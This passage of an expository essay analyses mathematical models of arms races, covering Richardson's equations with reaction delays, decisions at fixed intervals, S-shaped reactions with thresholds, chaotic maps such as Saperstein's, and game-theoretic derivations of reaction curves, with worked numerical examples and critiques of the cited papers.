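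The pattern with the largest r reaches its limit first, so the whole system is stable only if τ is less than π divided by twice the size of the fastest growth rate. The mathematicians Teresa Faria and Anatoliy Martynyuk proved this in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. In terms of the original coefficients, with ab > kl, their condition is

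τ < π[(a + b) − √((a − b)² + 4kl)] / [4(ab − kl)].

For the shared example, this gives π × 0.4/0.56 = π/1.4 = 2.24 years. Hill's formula gives 6.73 years, and Faria and Martynyuk found that his limit is always three times too large. Hill's limit corresponds to ωτ = 3π/2, where the cosine is also zero but the sine has the wrong sign.

The next table shows what happens to the lopsided pattern in the example. Hill's formula would call every row stable.

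| Delay (years) | Length of a full swing (years) | Size of the imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no swings | halves every 1.0 years |
| 0.5 | no swings | halves every 0.5 years |
| 1 | 5.7 | halves every 1.2 years |
| 2 | 8.3 | halves every 17 years |
| 3 | 11.1 | doubles every 10 years |
| 5 | 16.8 | doubles every 6 years |

A short delay speeds up recovery. The imbalance was larger half a year ago than it is now, so the two sides correct it more strongly than they would with current figures. With longer delays they overcorrect. Since one side is above its equilibrium whenever the other is below, the two sides take turns building up and cutting back. The shared pattern, in which both sides rise and fall together, remains stable up to a delay of 7.85 years.

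Faria and Martynyuk leave open whether the delay limit is lower for more aggressive countries. For constant coefficients, their formula implies that it is. Raising k from 0.3 to almost 1.0, the point at which the race would run away even without a delay, lowers the limit from 2.24 to 1.75 years. More fatigue also lowers the limit. Doubling a to 0.8 reduces it to 1.68 years, although it makes the undelayed race more stable. If k and l are both zero, so that neither side reacts to the other, the limit is still only 3.14 years, which means late fatigue alone can cause these swings.

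They also warn that a system risks getting out of control when the strength of the response multiplied by the delay exceeds 1/e (about 0.37), which in the example means a delay of more than 0.53 years. But the 1/e limit is a condition for one of their proofs, which allows the coefficients to change over time. With constant coefficients, the lopsided pattern starts to swing at 1/e, and the swings do not start to grow until the product reaches π/2 (about 1.57).

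### A lasting cycle or a jump away

In the straight-line equations, swings past the limit keep growing until one side has no arms left and the equations stop making sense. Real reactions probably weaken or strengthen as arms levels move far from equilibrium. Faria and Martynyuk add such curves to the model and show that, close to the limit, the size s of the swings follows

s′ = K₁μs + K₂s³

where μ is the delay minus its critical value. K₁ is always positive, so small swings grow once the delay passes the limit. What happens next depends on K₂, which comes from the curves.

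If K₂ is negative, the swings stop growing at a size of √(K₁μ/|K₂|), and the two sides settle into a lasting cycle. Faria and Martynyuk describe this as a chronic arms race, in which countries build up, tire, relax and become afraid again. If K₂ is positive, the swings grow faster as they get larger, and the system jumps away from equilibrium. A large enough shock can then set off the jump even when the delay is slightly below the limit. Their result covers only curves without quadratic terms. It also covers only behaviour near equilibrium, so it doesn't show where the system goes after the jump.

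They suggest that a cycle is likely if people tire of hatred as arsenals grow, and an explosion if more missiles bring ever more hatred. This fits their formula if hostility responds to the rival's arms, but the signs are reversed if it responds to a side's own arms. Ever-growing hostility then partly cancels fatigue when a side is far above equilibrium, so the side corrects less strongly and overshoots less.

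### When only news of the rival is late

Now suppose each side feels the cost of its own arms immediately but sees the rival's arms τ years late:

x′(t) = ky(t − τ) − ax(t) + g

y′(t) = lx(t − τ) − by(t) + h

A pattern that changes at the rate λ must satisfy

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kle^(−2λτ).

On the borderline of stability, λ = iω. The exponential then has size 1, so the right side has size kl. The left side, (iω + a)(iω + b), has size √(ω² + a²) × √(ω² + b²), which is at least ab. If ab > kl, the two sides cannot be equal, so the system never reaches the borderline. Since it is stable without a delay, it remains stable however long the delay is.

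The delay slows recovery. In the shared example, a disturbance that affects both sides takes 8.6 years to halve with a five-year delay, compared with 3.5 years without one. The delay also slows a runaway race, but doesn't stop it. With k = 1.2, a five-year delay lengthens the eventual doubling time from 16 years to 55.

Mathematicians have proved more general versions of this result for positive systems, in which quantities that start at or above zero stay there. *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications* (2015) shows that such a system, with a different fixed delay for each term, is stable for all delays if and only if it is stable without any. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) extends this to delays that change over time but stay below some maximum. A stable group of ten nations would therefore remain stable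 even if some had much slower intelligence services than others. These theorems do not cover Hill's model, because they require every delayed coefficient to be zero or positive. His delayed fatigue coefficients are negative, so a nation in his model can keep scrapping weapons after it has none left.

### Which assumption fits a real government

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it. That is true in Hill's model, but it depends on how late the fatigue term is. If each side responds to its own arms after σ years, and neither 2aσ nor 2bσ is more than 1, a similar calculation shows that a system with ab > kl stays stable however late each side sees the rival's arms. In the shared example, σ can be as long as one year.

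Slow factories need not delay fatigue either. If weapons take three years to arrive, a government that counts its orders knows how many weapons it will own by then and can base today's decision on that number. When the new weapons arrive, the fatigue term matches the current arms level, and only the information about the rival is three years old. Hill's version suits a government that ignores its order book, or a public that objects to the cost only after the bills arrive. Any claim that slow responses are dangerous, for states or for AI companies, therefore needs evidence about how each side responds to its own burden.

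A government might try to make up for old information by forecasting, but this may itself make the arms race unstable. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) describe a model in which two countries divide their resources between arms and consumption. The equilibrium is stable if both countries are short-sighted, but it may not be if they predict each other's future arms from current levels and rates of change.

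The same thing can happen in the version where only news of the rival is late. Suppose each side forecasts the rival's current level by taking its level from τ years ago and adding τ years of growth at the rate observed then. Each side now reacts to the other's rate of arming as well as its level, and a change in one side's rate comes back to it multiplied by klτ². The changes grow with each round if klτ² is greater than 1, which happens when τ exceeds 1/√(kl), or 4.1 years in the example. Without forecasts, there was no limit on the delay.

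### Decisions at intervals

Governments also tend to decide on arms at fixed times. Suppose both sides review their arms every T years and set a rate of arming that stays constant until the next review. The first side's level then changes between reviews by

T(ky − ax + g)

where x and y are the levels at the last review. Each pattern of departure is multiplied by 1 − rT from one review to the next. It dies away only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so T must be less than 2/r for the larger r. In the shared example the limit is 2/0.7 = 2.86 years.

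The table shows the first side's arms level when it starts 10 units above its equilibrium of 46.4 and its rival starts 10 units below its own.

| Review | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1st | 49.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| 2nd | 47.3 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| 3rd | 46.7 | 45.8 | 33.1 |
| 4th | 46.5 | 46.7 | 61.1 |

With yearly reviews, the imbalance shrinks smoothly. With reviews every two years, each review overshoots, but by less than the last. With reviews every three years, each review multiplies the imbalance by −1.1, so the sides reverse positions and the imbalance grows by 10%.

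Acting only at regular reviews is another form of delay. *Data-driven analysis and control of continuous-time systems under aperiodic sampling* (2020), a paper on control engineering, describes acting on the last measured value as a delay that grows from zero to the length of the interval, then resets to zero. The limit of 2.86 years is longer than Hill's corrected limit of 2.24 because the figures are out of date by the full interval only just before the next review. It also follows that if fatigue works continuously and only the reaction to the rival waits for reviews, the system is stable for any interval when ab > kl.

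Delays and intervals between decisions can together destabilise a system that would be stable with either alone. The shared example is stable with just a two-year delay or just yearly decisions. But if governments decide once a year using figures for both sides that are already two years old, those figures age from two to three years while each decision is in force. The imbalance then swings with a period of nearly ten years, and the swings double in size about every 19 years.

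Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko (2026), in *Forecasting Defense Spending of Conflicting Parties under Uncertainty*, apply a yearly version of the equations to Ukraine and Russia. They set Ukraine's defence coefficient at 0.1 and its fatigue at 0.08, and Russia's at 0.6 and 0.01. Since ab is only 0.0008 and kl is 0.06, the race is unstable, and both budgets eventually grow by about 20% a year. Starting from planned 2026 budgets of $95.5 billion for Ukraine and $217 billion for Russia, and before any extra Ukrainian investment, the equations give $128 billion and $325 billion for 2028. When applied to the 2025 budgets, the same coefficients predict both planned 2026 budgets to within 1%. When applied to the 2022 budgets, however, they give $47 billion for Ukraine in 2023, and the actual budget was $65 billion.

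### A real interval or an error of computation

A computer usually solves differential equations by taking small steps, and the simplest method, named after Euler, uses the same formula as the model of periodic reviews. It holds the rate of change constant for one step, then recalculates it. Someone who used three-year steps to solve Richardson's original equations for the shared example would get the growing swings in the last column of the table, although the true solution is stable and has no swings at all. (With curved reactions, steps that are too long can even produce chaos.)

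If the swings disappear when the modeller shortens the step and runs the calculation again, the step caused them. Such swings are an error if the governments adjust their arms more or less continuously. But if the governments fix their plans for three years at a time, the swings are a prediction of the model, and a shorter step would describe governments that review their plans more often. In that case, the modeller should hold each decision constant for three years and use much smaller steps for anything that changes in between, such as the effects of continuous fatigue.

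Delay equations need the same care, because the computer must store the recent past as a list of separate values. Wernecke and colleagues divide the delay into equal segments and find that the calculated growth rates rapidly approach the correct ones as they add segments.

Even with a stable method, assuming yearly rather than continuous decisions changes the results, as the choice of time step did for the 1909–13 budgets. With the coefficients for Ukraine and Russia, long-run growth is 20% a year if governments decide yearly and 22% if they react continuously. In the shared example, 30% of a lopsided disturbance remains after a year with yearly decisions, compared with 50% with continuous reactions.

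## Replacing straight-line reactions with curves, and when chaos appears

Straight-line reactions cannot hold far from equilibrium, whether governments decide yearly or continuously. If Russia's planned 2026 budget of $217 billion grew by the 20% a year that the coefficients for Ukraine and Russia imply, it would pass $8 trillion in twenty years, several times the size of the Russian economy. Fear may also level off well before money runs out, since a country that its rival can already destroy has little more to fear from another thousand warheads. A side that has fallen far enough behind may also stop competing.

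Curved reactions allow for all of this but, as Smith notes, the neat results of the linear model no longer hold, and there may be several equilibria instead of one. The modeller also has to choose the shape of the curve, usually with no data from the levels where the shape matters most.

### When the weaker side gives up

Richardson himself proposed a curved version, in which he added a term for what he called submissiveness:

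x′ = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − ax + g

The equation for y has the same form. The coefficient σ measures how easily a side is cowed. As the rival's lead grows, the bracket shrinks, and it becomes negative once the lead exceeds 1/σ. The rival's arms then make the weaker side disarm.

Suppose k = 0.3, a = 0.4 and g = 10, as before, and σ = 0.01, so that the reaction changes sign when the rival leads by 100 units. If a side has 20 units and its rival has 100, the weaker side arms at 8 units a year, compared with 32 in the original equation. If the rival has 200, the weaker side disarms at 46 units a year, whereas in the original equation it arms at 62.

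When the two sides are level, y − x is zero and the term vanishes, so submissiveness does not restrain a race between well-matched rivals. But it can make their equilibrium unstable. If two similar sides each hold e units at equilibrium, a small lead changes at the rate 2kσe − (k + a). Here that rate is positive, and the lead grows, when e is above about 117. With grievances of 10 each, both sides settle at 100 units and a small lead dies away. With grievances of 15, the equilibrium is at 150 units, and a small lead grows because it intimidates the side that is behind.

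### Limits on hostility and on budgets

The grievance terms, g and h, can also vary. In *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025) let them depend on time and both arms levels in any way that keeps them within fixed limits. They believe the media stir up hostility to control public opinion, and that civil society or international organisations should keep it within those limits. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* leaves open how such a "propaganda ceiling" affects the chance of stabilising a race.

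With no delay and the other coefficients constant, a limit on hostility also limits arms in the stable shared example. If hostility never exceeds 10 for one side and 5 for the other, their arms cannot stay above 46.4 and 28.6 units in the long run, however much hostility fluctuates. If k is 1.2, limiting hostility does not stop the race, because the fear term, ky, has no upper limit.

Martynyuk and colleagues also let the defence and fatigue coefficients vary, which makes the usual test unreliable. Suppose the fatigue coefficients a and b are both 0.5, and the two sides take turns being more alarmed, so that the defence coefficients k and l are 1.0 and 0.2 one year and swap values the next. Every year ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.20, so the system would be stable if either year's coefficients lasted. But each side becomes more alarmed just after its rival has built up, and both sides' arms eventually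 grow by about 19% every two years.

For a system without hostility, Martynyuk and colleagues prove stability if ab is at least (k + l)² at all times. Their proof tracks x² + y², which cannot increase if (k + l)xy is no larger than ax² + by². That requires only that 4ab be at least (k + l)², so their condition is four times stricter than necessary. The shared example fails their condition, with ab = 0.20 and (k + l)² = 0.25. The looser condition correctly accepts that example and rejects the alternating one.

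Smith mentions that Håkan Wiberg also limited budgets by assuming fixed resources. In *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race*, Metz and Viorel (2020) let the economies grow. In their model, the two sides' security levels always add up to one, and each side spends on its military in proportion to its insecurity, up to a ceiling. They prove that nothing in the model grows without limit.

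The race still has lasting effects. In one of Metz and Viorel's examples, a country with technology 20% better than its rival's ends up with 2.2 times as much capital per worker. Without military spending, the same growth equations would give a ratio of 1.3. The weaker country is less secure, so it spends a larger share on arms and has less left to invest. Metz and Viorel think this supports the view that competing with a faster-growing rival damaged the Soviet economy, but the result depends on their assumption that the more secure one side is, the less secure the other must be.

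### Two resting points and a threshold

Fear may be slight while a rival has few arms, rise steeply as it builds up, and then level off. This gives an S-shaped reaction curve. For two equal sides with a fatigue coefficient of 1 per year and no grievances, a simple example is

x′ = 5y²/(4 + y²) − x

y′ = 5x²/(4 + x²) − y.

A rival with half a unit of arms provokes a reaction of only 0.3, one with two units provokes 2.5, and no rival can provoke more than 5. At equilibrium the two sides must have equal arms, because if one had more, the other would react more strongly and have more itself, which is a contradiction. So x = 5x²/(4 + x²), which gives x = 0 or x² − 5x + 4 = 0. The equilibria are therefore at 0, 1 and 4 units each.

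Close to an equilibrium, the curve is nearly straight, and its slope, s, acts as the defence coefficient. The shared pattern changes at the rate s − 1, and the lopsided pattern at the rate −s − 1.

| Arms of each side | Slope of the reaction | Shared pattern (per year) | Lopsided pattern (per year) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | stable |
| 1 | 1.6 | +0.6 | −2.6 | unstable |
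| 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 | stable |

Two sides that start with equal arms below 1 unit disarm, while two that start above 1 unit move to 4 units. The linear model also has a threshold when it combines goodwill with instability, but sides that start above it arm without limit.

Because of the threshold, a temporary event can have permanent effects. Suppose both sides are disarmed when a border dispute gives each a grievance of 1 unit a year. They would reach the threshold after about 14 months. If the dispute ends after a year, each side has 0.84 units, which falls to less than 0.1 over the next five years. If it ends after a year and a half, each has 1.4 units, which grows to 3.5 over the next five years, even though there is no longer a grievance to explain the weapons.

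A temporary arms limit works the same way in reverse. If a treaty cuts both sides from 4 units to 0.8 and then lapses, both keep disarming without it. If it cuts them to 1.5, they return to 3.5 within five years. One-sided disarmament fails here. If one side scraps all its arms while the other still has 4 units, both eventually return to 4.

In a stable linear race, by contrast, no temporary limit has a lasting effect. So the case for a short treaty depends on whether the real reaction curve has a threshold and where it is. An analyst could not learn either from budget figures for a period when both sides stayed near 4 units, since those figures would cover only the flat upper part of the curve.

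### Increasing returns to scale

Thresholds of this kind may also come from the way weapons are produced. Production has increasing returns to scale if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Software is a clear case, since writing the first copy is expensive and further copies cost almost nothing. Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argue that modern weapons increasingly have this property because they depend on information, electronics and computers. (AI that speeds up its own development would be an extreme case.)

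In their article, subtitled "The end of the Richardson paradigm?", they conclude that a new paradigm should replace Richardson's. They argue that his model assumes constant or diminishing returns and cannot account for some modern arms races. With increasing returns, there may be several stable equilibria, and an arms control agreement could move both sides from a high one to a lower one, where both are better off. The rivals might also specialise and sell each other weapons, or a third country might supply both.

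Smith adds that increasing returns also strengthen whichever side already dominates a technology. That side's opponents then have reason to switch to something different, such as terrorism, and two equations for the same kind of weapon cannot represent that switch.

This is a good argument against straight lines, but a weaker one against Richardson's basic idea. The S-shaped example has two stable equilibria and is still a model of fear and fatigue. Richardson's equations have no term for production. If x is military spending, returns to scale affect what the money buys, and so how much a rival fears it. The modeller can represent this by bending the reaction curve. Trade in weapons between rivals is harder to include, because x and y then no longer measure what each side produces for itself.

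### What chaos is, and what it requires

In mathematics, chaos is irregular behaviour produced by rules that involve no randomness. A chaotic system stays within limits but never settles down or repeats itself. Two histories that start almost identically move apart roughly exponentially until they no longer resemble each other. A runaway arms race, by contrast, has no upper limit and may be easy to forecast.

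Two smooth equations in continuous time cannot produce chaos if nothing else affects them. The two arms levels can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the equations allow only one direction of travel from each point, so paths can never cross. A path that stays within a limited area is confined by its own earlier track. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, it must approach an equilibrium, a closed loop or a circuit of paths joining equilibria. If each side always reacts more strongly when its rival has more arms, as in the S-shaped example, loops are impossible too.

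A third nation gives paths room to pass over and under each other. With a delay, the future depends on past arms levels as well as present ones. A delay can also cause regular cycles on its own. An outside influence that varies over time can send arms levels in different directions from the same point at different times. Yearly decisions remove the restriction altogether, because arms levels then jump from one point to the next without passing through those in between. None of these changes guarantees chaos, which also requires curved reactions. The earlier three-nation and yearly models were linear, so they could swing or run away but could not be chaotic.

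### Saperstein's map

The physicist Alvin Saperstein published the best-known chaotic model of an arms race in *Nature* in 1984. Here x and y are the fractions of their available resources that two countries devote to arms each year, and n is the year:

xₙ₊₁ = 4pyₙ(1 − yₙ)

yₙ₊₁ = 4qxₙ(1 − xₙ)

The coefficients p and q lie between 0 and 1. Each country's spending rises with its rival's spending from the previous year until the rival's spending reaches one half, then falls as the rival's spending increases further. At its peak, this response equals p for one country and q for the other.

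If the two countries are alike (p = q), the outcome depends only on p. Below 0.25 both disarm, and between 0.25 and 0.75 they settle at a constant share of 1 − 1/(4p). Above 0.75 spending alternates between high and low years, and as p rises further the pattern repeats every four years, then every eight, and so on. Chaos begins at about 0.892, although some higher values still give regular cycles. Unequal countries can also be chaotic, for example with p = 1 and q = 0.5.

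The table shows two histories with p = q = 0.95. Both countries start at 30.0% in one history and at 30.1% in the other.

| Year | Start at 30.0% | Start at 30.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| 8 | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| 12 | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| 16 | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| 18 | 85.2% | 23.4% |

For twelve years, the first history would have been a fair forecast of the second. Six years later it was useless.

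Saperstein saw the change from predictable to chaotic behaviour as a model for the outbreak of war, and applied the map to European military spending between the world wars. Each coefficient p can be calculated from one observed response. If a country spends 5% the year after its rival spent 4%, p is 0.05/(4 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 0.33. If it spends 17% the year after its rival spent 5%, p is 0.895, just inside the chaotic range for two similar countries.

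But rearmament that fast is not evidence of chaos. At such low shares the curve is almost a straight line, xₙ₊₁ = 4pyₙ, and the figures would show only rapid growth. Chaos comes from the falling half of the curve. If neither country ever spends more than half its resources on arms, higher spending by one always leads to higher spending by the other, and each country's spending, compared every two years, keeps moving in one direction. So in this map, chaos is possible only if at least one country sometimes spends more than half.

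With p = q = 0.95, spending ranges from 18% to 95% of resources. American military spending did not exceed 10% of national income even at the height of the Cold War, according to World Bank figures that Metz and Viorel cite. The map would be less extreme if "available resources" meant only what a government could realistically spend on arms, but the modeller would need to measure that limit. The modeller also could not tell from a coefficient estimated at low spending shares whether the curve turns down at high ones.

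### Missile defence and spending limits

Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI*, studied a more concrete question, the impact of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a defence against ballistic missiles. The model's six variables are each side's stocks of intercontinental missiles, anti-missile systems, and weapons against those systems, such as anti-satellite weapons. A computer recalculated the stocks step by step from rules for buying weapons, randomly varying the build-up rates to represent unpredictable human decisions.

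In Saperstein and Mayer-Kress's model, missile defences prolonged the race in offensive weapons for most combinations of coefficients. The two sides cut their missiles only if each missile carried far fewer warheads than was then usual, or if offensive weapons were much less accurate. The model became unstable when either offensive or defensive build-up accelerated strongly, which they interpreted as a transition to chaos. Because the model includes random changes, irregular results alone would not show chaos. A test would have to remove those changes and check whether nearby starting points still diverge. The main finding about missile defence does not depend on whether the model is chaotic.

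A year later, Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, returned to a model closer to Richardson's. They kept terms for defence, fatigue and grievance, but used yearly steps and made arming slow down as spending approached the most a country could afford. A simple model of this type is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (kyₙ − axₙ + g)(1 − xₙ/M)

where M is the limit, with a matching equation for y. If two similar sides have equal arms and no grievances, this becomes

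xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (k − a)xₙ(1 − xₙ/M).

The result depends on Richardson's instability coefficient, k − a. If it is between 0 and 2 per year, both sides' arms levels settle at the limit, though they overshoot it first if the coefficient is above 1. Between 2 and about 2.57, they swing around the limit in regular cycles. Between about 2.57 and 3, they are chaotic for most values of the coefficient. Above 3, they can overshoot so far that the next year's cut would leave both sides with negative arms.

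Two lightly armed countries would have to multiply their arms by more than 3.5 in a single year to reach the chaotic range. The threshold is the same in Saperstein's map, where chaos begins at 4p = 3.57. On Richardson's plot for 1909–13, the slope is only 1.15 per year when each year's increase is plotted against the total at the start of that year. That race was steep but far from chaotic by this standard, and a limit on budgets would simply have stopped it.

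### Rich and poor rivals

In 1998, Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono revised Richardson's equations so that old enmity promotes arming, deterrence restrains it, and each side's defence reaction is a curved function of the gap between the two sides' arms. According to Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998), large gaps can lead some states to act irrationally, and slow responses to crises make the outcome more chaotic. Chaos is most likely when the two economies are very unequal, as with the United States and Iraq, according to an American Institute of Physics bulletin that Choate (1998) forwarded in *update.403 (fwd)*.

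*Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) presents a yearly model with asymmetric, curved armament strategies. In this model, complicated behaviour occurs only if neither country has an absolute advantage in both its level of arms and its ability to keep paying for them. The United States had both advantages over Iraq, so the model would rule out chaos in the case given as an example for Tomochi and Kono's model. Both models have curved reactions, and nobody has measured a real reaction curve well enough to choose between them.

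### From chaos to war

Several of these authors treat the onset of chaos as a sign of war. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* equates chaos with war and calms the modelled race using an algorithm that stabilises chaotic systems with small, well-timed corrections. Saperstein's *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* uses unpredictability to represent crisis instability and a possible outbreak of war. On this basis, it compares the stability of two-power and many-power systems, and how prone democracies and autocracies are to war. Physics World reports that Tomochi and Kono consider their model more realistic than Richardson's, with small, isolated countries such as Serbia taking more dangerous actions.

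No variable in Saperstein's map represents an attack or a decision to launch one, so the step from chaos to war is an added assumption. Any answer about democracies or many-power systems depends on that assumption too. It has a reasonable basis, since leaders manage a crisis by foreseeing what their actions will lead to, and they are more likely to miscalculate if small causes can have large and unforeseeable effects. But the equations describe budgets or weapons over years, while a crisis may last only days. A country's arms level may be impossible to predict ten years ahead even if its rival knows it well today.

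The history of 1914 also counts against the assumption that unpredictable arms levels warn of war. The European arms race of 1909–13 ended in war, although its combined spending followed Richardson's straight line almost exactly. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress themselves warned against equating chaos that stays within limits with the outbreak of war, and thought that instability was the real danger. Their distinction is mathematically sound, but a runaway race does not imply an attack either.

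It is also unclear whether any arms race has ever been chaotic. Faber et al. (1995), in *Chaos theory and social science*, point out that both *Nature* papers left open how well their models matched real arms races. They also quote a 1989 judgement that the evidence for chaos was "only suggestive" even in economics, which has far more data.

Studying yearly budgets for longer is unlikely to show whether arms races are chaotic. Methods for detecting chaos need at least about a hundred observations and work best with a thousand or more, whereas Richardson's main test used five yearly totals. A century of budgets would reach the minimum, but it would span several wars, governments and generations of weapons, and the methods assume that the same rules apply throughout. Irregular spending could just as well come from elections, recessions or changes in the rival's plans. A failed forecast for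 next year isn't good evidence of chaos either, because chaotic systems are usually predictable over short periods. In the example with p = q = 0.95, a starting error of 0.1 percentage points was still less than 1 point after eight years.

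## Deriving the reactions from what each side wants

In every version so far, the modeller chooses how strongly each side reacts. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, complains that Richardson's states "react automatically" and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack. A modeller can instead start from what each side wants and what arms cost it, then calculate the reaction that serves it best.

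Deriving the reactions from what each side wants is useful even to someone who only needs a forecast. A coefficient estimated from past budgets stays valid only as long as the circumstances behind it last. If weapons become more expensive, or a new government wants superiority where the old one wanted parity, the modeller has to know which coefficients will change and by how much.

### Reaction curves as choices

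In Richardson's equation, one side moves towards its reaction curve, (k/a)y + g/a, at rate a. The race settles if the product of the slopes of the two sides' curves, k/a and l/b, is less than one.

Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, treats the reaction curve as a choice, the best weapons stock for a side to have given its opponent's stock. To derive such a curve, suppose a side wants θ times its rival's arms plus a fixed margin of m units. Arms are also a burden, so it chooses x to minimise

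cx²/2 + w(θy + m − x)²/2

where c measures the burden and w how much the side minds falling short. Because both terms are squared, each further unit of burden or shortfall hurts more than the last. At the best x, the cost of one more unit equals the benefit, so cx = w(θy + m − x). This gives

x = (θy + m)/(1 + c/w).

If c/w is 0.25, the side buys 80% of what it would like to have. Its reaction curve has slope θ/(1 + c/w), and for two equal sides the slopes multiply to less than one only if

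θ < 1 + c/w.

The table shows the results for two equal sides with c/w = 0.25 and m = 10.

| Wanted ratio to the rival (θ) | Slope of each reaction curve | Balance point (units each) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 13.3 | arms settle |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 40 | arms settle |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 200 | arms settle |
| 1.3 | 1.04 | −200 | runaway race |

Whenever arms cost anything, 1 is less than 1 + c/w, so two sides that want parity, with or without a fixed margin, always settle, as in the rivalry version of the equations. If each side wants 1.3 times the other's arms, both build without limit when c/w is 0.25 but settle at 50 units each when it is 0.5. If only one side wants that ratio and its rival wants parity, they settle even when c/w is 0.25, at 97 and 86 units respectively.

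This aim determines the level a side moves toward, but the modeller still has to supply the speed a. With a = 0.4 and θ = 1.3, the defence coefficient is 0.4 × 1.04 = 0.416. The instability coefficient is only 0.016 per year, so the distance from the balance point doubles every 43 years.

### Thinking does not end the race

With θ = 1, each side wants to be 10 units ahead, and both end up level at 40. If w is 1 and c is 0.25, each side has a loss of 200 from its arms and 50 from the missing lead. If neither side had arms, each would lose only the 50. But a side with an unarmed rival would cut its own loss from 50 to 10 by buying 8 units. Each side is better off arming whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Smith names as the other influential way of modelling arms races.

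These two sides have stopped to think, as Richardson hoped people would, but they still follow his equations. They would have to decide jointly to escape the race.

An analyst also cannot infer a side's aim from its reaction alone. In the shared example, the first side's reaction curve is 0.75y + 25. If c/w is 0.25, this curve fits a side that wants 94% of its rival's arms plus 31 units, but if c/w is 1, it fits a side that wants one and a half times its rival's arms plus 50 units. Spending figures would therefore look the same for a government content with rough parity and for one that seeks clear superiority but finds arms expensive. The analyst would need separate evidence about costs or aims to tell them apart.

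Some aims reverse the sign of the reaction. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, and each unit of arms costs 1. If the rival has y units, a side's best reply is to hold 10√y − y units. That is 16 units when the rival has 4, 25 when it has 25, and 16 again when it has 64. Once the rival has more than 25 units, the best reply falls as the rival arms further, much as in Richardson's idea of submissiveness.

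*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) models armed groups whose best reply to more arms elsewhere is always to arm less. Such groups would arm more when others disarm, but the paper wrongly infers that visible disarmament by some groups would lead others to arm less too.

### Guns or consumption

In 1972 the economist Dagobert Brito replaced the one-off choice with a plan over time. As Brito and Intriligator summarise it, each country maximises

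∫ e^(−rt) U[C, D(x, y)] dt

subject to

x′ = Z − δx and C + Z = Y.

Here Y is national income, which the country divides between consumption, C, and spending on weapons, Z. Upkeep on a stock of x weapons takes δx a year. D is an index of how well defended the country is. It rises with the country's own weapons, each adding less than the one before, and falls with the enemy's. U is the satisfaction the country gets from consumption and defence together, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future.

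Once the stock has settled, the extra defence from the last unit spent on weapons must be worth the consumption lost by keeping it, which is r + δ per year. Brito showed that equilibrium levels exist if weapons have these properties. Richardson's straight-line equations put no limit on the stock, but here income does, because consumption would fall to zero if upkeep used up everything the country produced. With an income of 100 and δ = 0.1, a country must settle below 1,000 units, however frightened it is.

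This equilibrium is stable for short-sighted countries because each treats its rival's present stock as permanent, building up when its own stock is below its reaction curve and cutting back when it is above. The curves may bend and cross more than once, and then only the crossings where the product of the slopes is less than one are stable. The equilibrium may become unstable if countries extrapolate from their rival's current rate of arming or get news of the rival late.

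Neither kind of country is very sensible. A short-sighted one is wrong about its rival every year that the rival keeps arming, and one that extrapolates ignores how its own purchases will affect what the rival does.

Brito's model also does not specify what the defence index measures. Michael Intriligator's missile-war equations provided a way to define it, and the two economists combined their work. In the combined model, military authorities calculate the best strategy for a nuclear war for any pair of missile stocks. Political authorities then use the expected results to decide how many missiles to buy. Intriligator's 1975 derivation of Richardson-type equations is part of the same line of work.

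### When only one side chooses

In *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races*, Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues (1977) gave one nation a goal and assumed that its rival followed Richardson's equation. The first nation chose the spending that best served its goal, which was drawn from writings on the balance of power. They estimated the coefficients from military spending up to 1972 for the United States and the Soviet Union, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and Israel and its Arab neighbours.

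They found that American and Soviet policies led to neither equilibrium nor stability when the figures covered only the two countries, but to both when the figures covered their whole alliances. Israel's policy was stable, but that of the Arab states (Egypt, Syria and Jordan) was not. The conclusion about the Cold War therefore depends on whether the modeller counts two countries or two alliances, and the modeller cannot work out from the goal which to count.

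The Soviet data are another reason for doubt. To correct for a change in Soviet accounting, Gillespie and colleagues compared average spending in the four years before and after 1960 and subtracted the whole difference from every later figure. This would also have removed any real increase in spending between the two periods, which a study of arms races needs to measure.

The model is also lopsided because one nation plans ahead while the other reacts mechanically. If both nations pursue goals, each must account for the other's choices, and the problem becomes a differential game.

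### Committing to a path or responding to the rival

The solution of a differential game depends on what each side can observe. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) explains the two standard cases. In an open-loop solution, each player sees the starting position and fixes its whole sequence of actions at once. In a feedback solution, each player sees the current position at every stage before choosing its next action. In both, no player can do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs.

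*Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (2026) sets a stricter test for a feedback plan, which must remain an equilibrium from every later date and every position the players could have reached by then. This rules out threats that a side would not want to carry out when the time came. The modeller finds such a plan by working backwards from the end of the game.

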